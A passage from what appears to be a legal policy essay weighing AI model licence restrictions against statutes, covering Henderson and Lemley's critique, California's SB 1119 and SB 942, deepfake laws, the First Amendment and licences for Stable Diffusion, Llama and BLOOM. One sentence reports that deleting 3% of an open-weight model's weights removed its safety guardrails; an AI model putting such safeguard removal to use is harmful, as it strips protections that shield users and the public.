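Henderson and Lemley favour bans of this kind. They argue that statutes, "not private fiat", should separate good uses of AI from bad ones. They think courts have been far too quick to enforce rules that companies post on their websites, and that many AI model terms protect the company at the public's expense. But they are "of two minds", because some restrictions are worth having. They advise policymakers not to rely on private enforcement until a court has tested it.

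They also found that some developers do little to make their models follow their own terms. The terms often forbid using a model for professional advice, yet the models they tested did not refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice. Such a ban may exist mainly to protect the developer if the advice is wrong, and it is hard to treat it as a considered judgement about which uses are dangerous.

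Their advice that developers depend more on technical safeguards is less convincing for open-weight models. In one experiment they cite, deleting 3% of a model's weights removed its safety guardrails.

A statute would solve several of a licensor's problems. It would bind people who got the weights from a mirror, and public investigators can often demand documents before they file a case. It could also give victims the right to sue. WilmerHale reports that SB 1119, a September 2026 California law on companion chatbots, lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, bring a claim. A similar law on fake sexual images would give the claim to the people shown in them, who have the most reason to pursue it, rather than to the developer, who holds it under Stable Diffusion's licence.

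Supporters of licences can answer, as McDuff and colleagues did, that legislatures are slow. In principle, a developer can forbid a newly discovered dangerous use on the day it releases a model. Stable Diffusion 2 came out in November 2022 under a licence that banned using it to harass others. Congress did not make it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent until May 2025. California passed SB 942 in 2024, brought it into force almost two years later, and then rewrote it within weeks.

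Licences also apply across borders more easily than statutes. Llama's terms come with the model even in countries that have no law on AI, and a multinational company's lawyers can read one document instead of comparing dozens of statutes. This makes compliance easier for companies that want to comply, but to stop one that does not, the developer may need a foreign court, which would have been little use to Meta in the ChatBIT case.

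A licence can also reflect what the developer knows about the model's technical limits, as BLOOM's does. A legislature could hardly write separate rules for every model on Hugging Face.

Some gaps in the law exist because the constitution limits what legislatures can ban. The First Amendment restricts the government but generally not private companies, so a licence can forbid speech that a statute cannot. California passed two laws against deceptive election deepfakes in 2024, and legal challenges have blocked both, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Those challenges did not affect Stable Diffusion 2's licence, which forbids spreading verifiably false information to harm others. But if someone used the model to fake a candidate's confession and no valid law covered it, a prosecutor could do nothing, and enforcement would depend on the model's developer,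 which is not known to have sued anyone over the licence.
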